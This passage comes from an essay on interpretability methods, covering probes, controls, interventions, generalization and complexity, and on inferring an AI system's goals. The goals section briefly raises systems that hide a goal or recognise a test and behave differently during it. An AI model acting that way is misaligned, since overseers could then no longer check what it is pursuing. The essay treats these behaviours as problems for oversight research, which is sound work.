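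Controls can at least show that the probe isn't producing the result itself. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell from a model's visual activations whether a question referred to a particular object. The probes succeeded in the middle and later layers when the question came before the picture. When the researchers left out the question or replaced it with a description, the probes did no better than chance.

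Interventions are another requirement, and researchers increasingly combine them with simple maps. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) uses both to argue that language models represent the positions of objects linearly. Critics of interventions point out that changing the activations might switch on a normally dormant pathway, so the network would behave as predicted for the wrong reason. Méloux and colleagues report the reply that the explanation still lets people predict and control the network. That is enough for engineering, but it doesn't show which format the network normally uses.

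A third test is whether the map works on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues tested *φ* on sentences with names absent from its training examples, it failed badly. This test seems the most promising because a map that performs the network's computation itself has to learn it from examples, and often works only on those examples. But *φ* worked on new sentences with familiar names, and the researchers don't know exactly why. How different the new inputs have to be is a matter of judgment.

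Finally, researchers could accept complicated maps but penalize them for their complexity. In the mango task, simpler and simpler maps worked as training went on, and by the end a linear one was nearly perfect. This suggests that a map's complexity reflects something real about the network. But nobody has found a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject an explanation because it needs one more neuron than its rival. Anderson had the same problem with parsimony. In practice, the evidence is strongest when several of these tests agree, as they do fairly well for Claude's line counting.

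### Formats and goals

People who worry about AI often want to know what a system is trying to achieve, which is a different question from how it stores information. The same goal could be stored in any format. A robot could represent its destination as a point on a map or as the proposition AT(CHARGER, KITCHEN), and it could head for the same place either way.

Part of the lesson about formats also applies to goals. A goal predicts behavior only together with beliefs, just as a format predicts behavior only together with a process. Someone who only sees a robot go to the kitchen can't tell whether it wants to recharge and believes the charger is there, or wants to fetch coffee and believes the coffee is there.

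But goals are easier to distinguish by behavior in one respect. Anderson's two theories make the same predictions for every possible experiment, whereas two goals usually lead to different actions in some situation. If the robot sees someone move the charger to the hall, the two explanations predict different journeys. This assumes that the robot updates its beliefs in a normal way, an assumption that serves the same purpose as Pylyshyn's fixed architecture. The practical difficulty is finding a situation where the actions would differ, especially if the system can recognize a test and behave differently in it.

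Goals are harder to detect inside a network because a probe needs examples with known answers. Researchers can count the characters in a line to check a probe for position, but they have no independent check on a goal that a system might be hiding. They could train a model to have a known goal and see whether the probe detects it, but the probe might not work on a goal that arose in some other way. Interventions may help more. If changing a few activations makes the robot seek coffee wherever the coffee is, even in unfamiliar buildings, that is good evidence about its goal, whatever format the goal is in.
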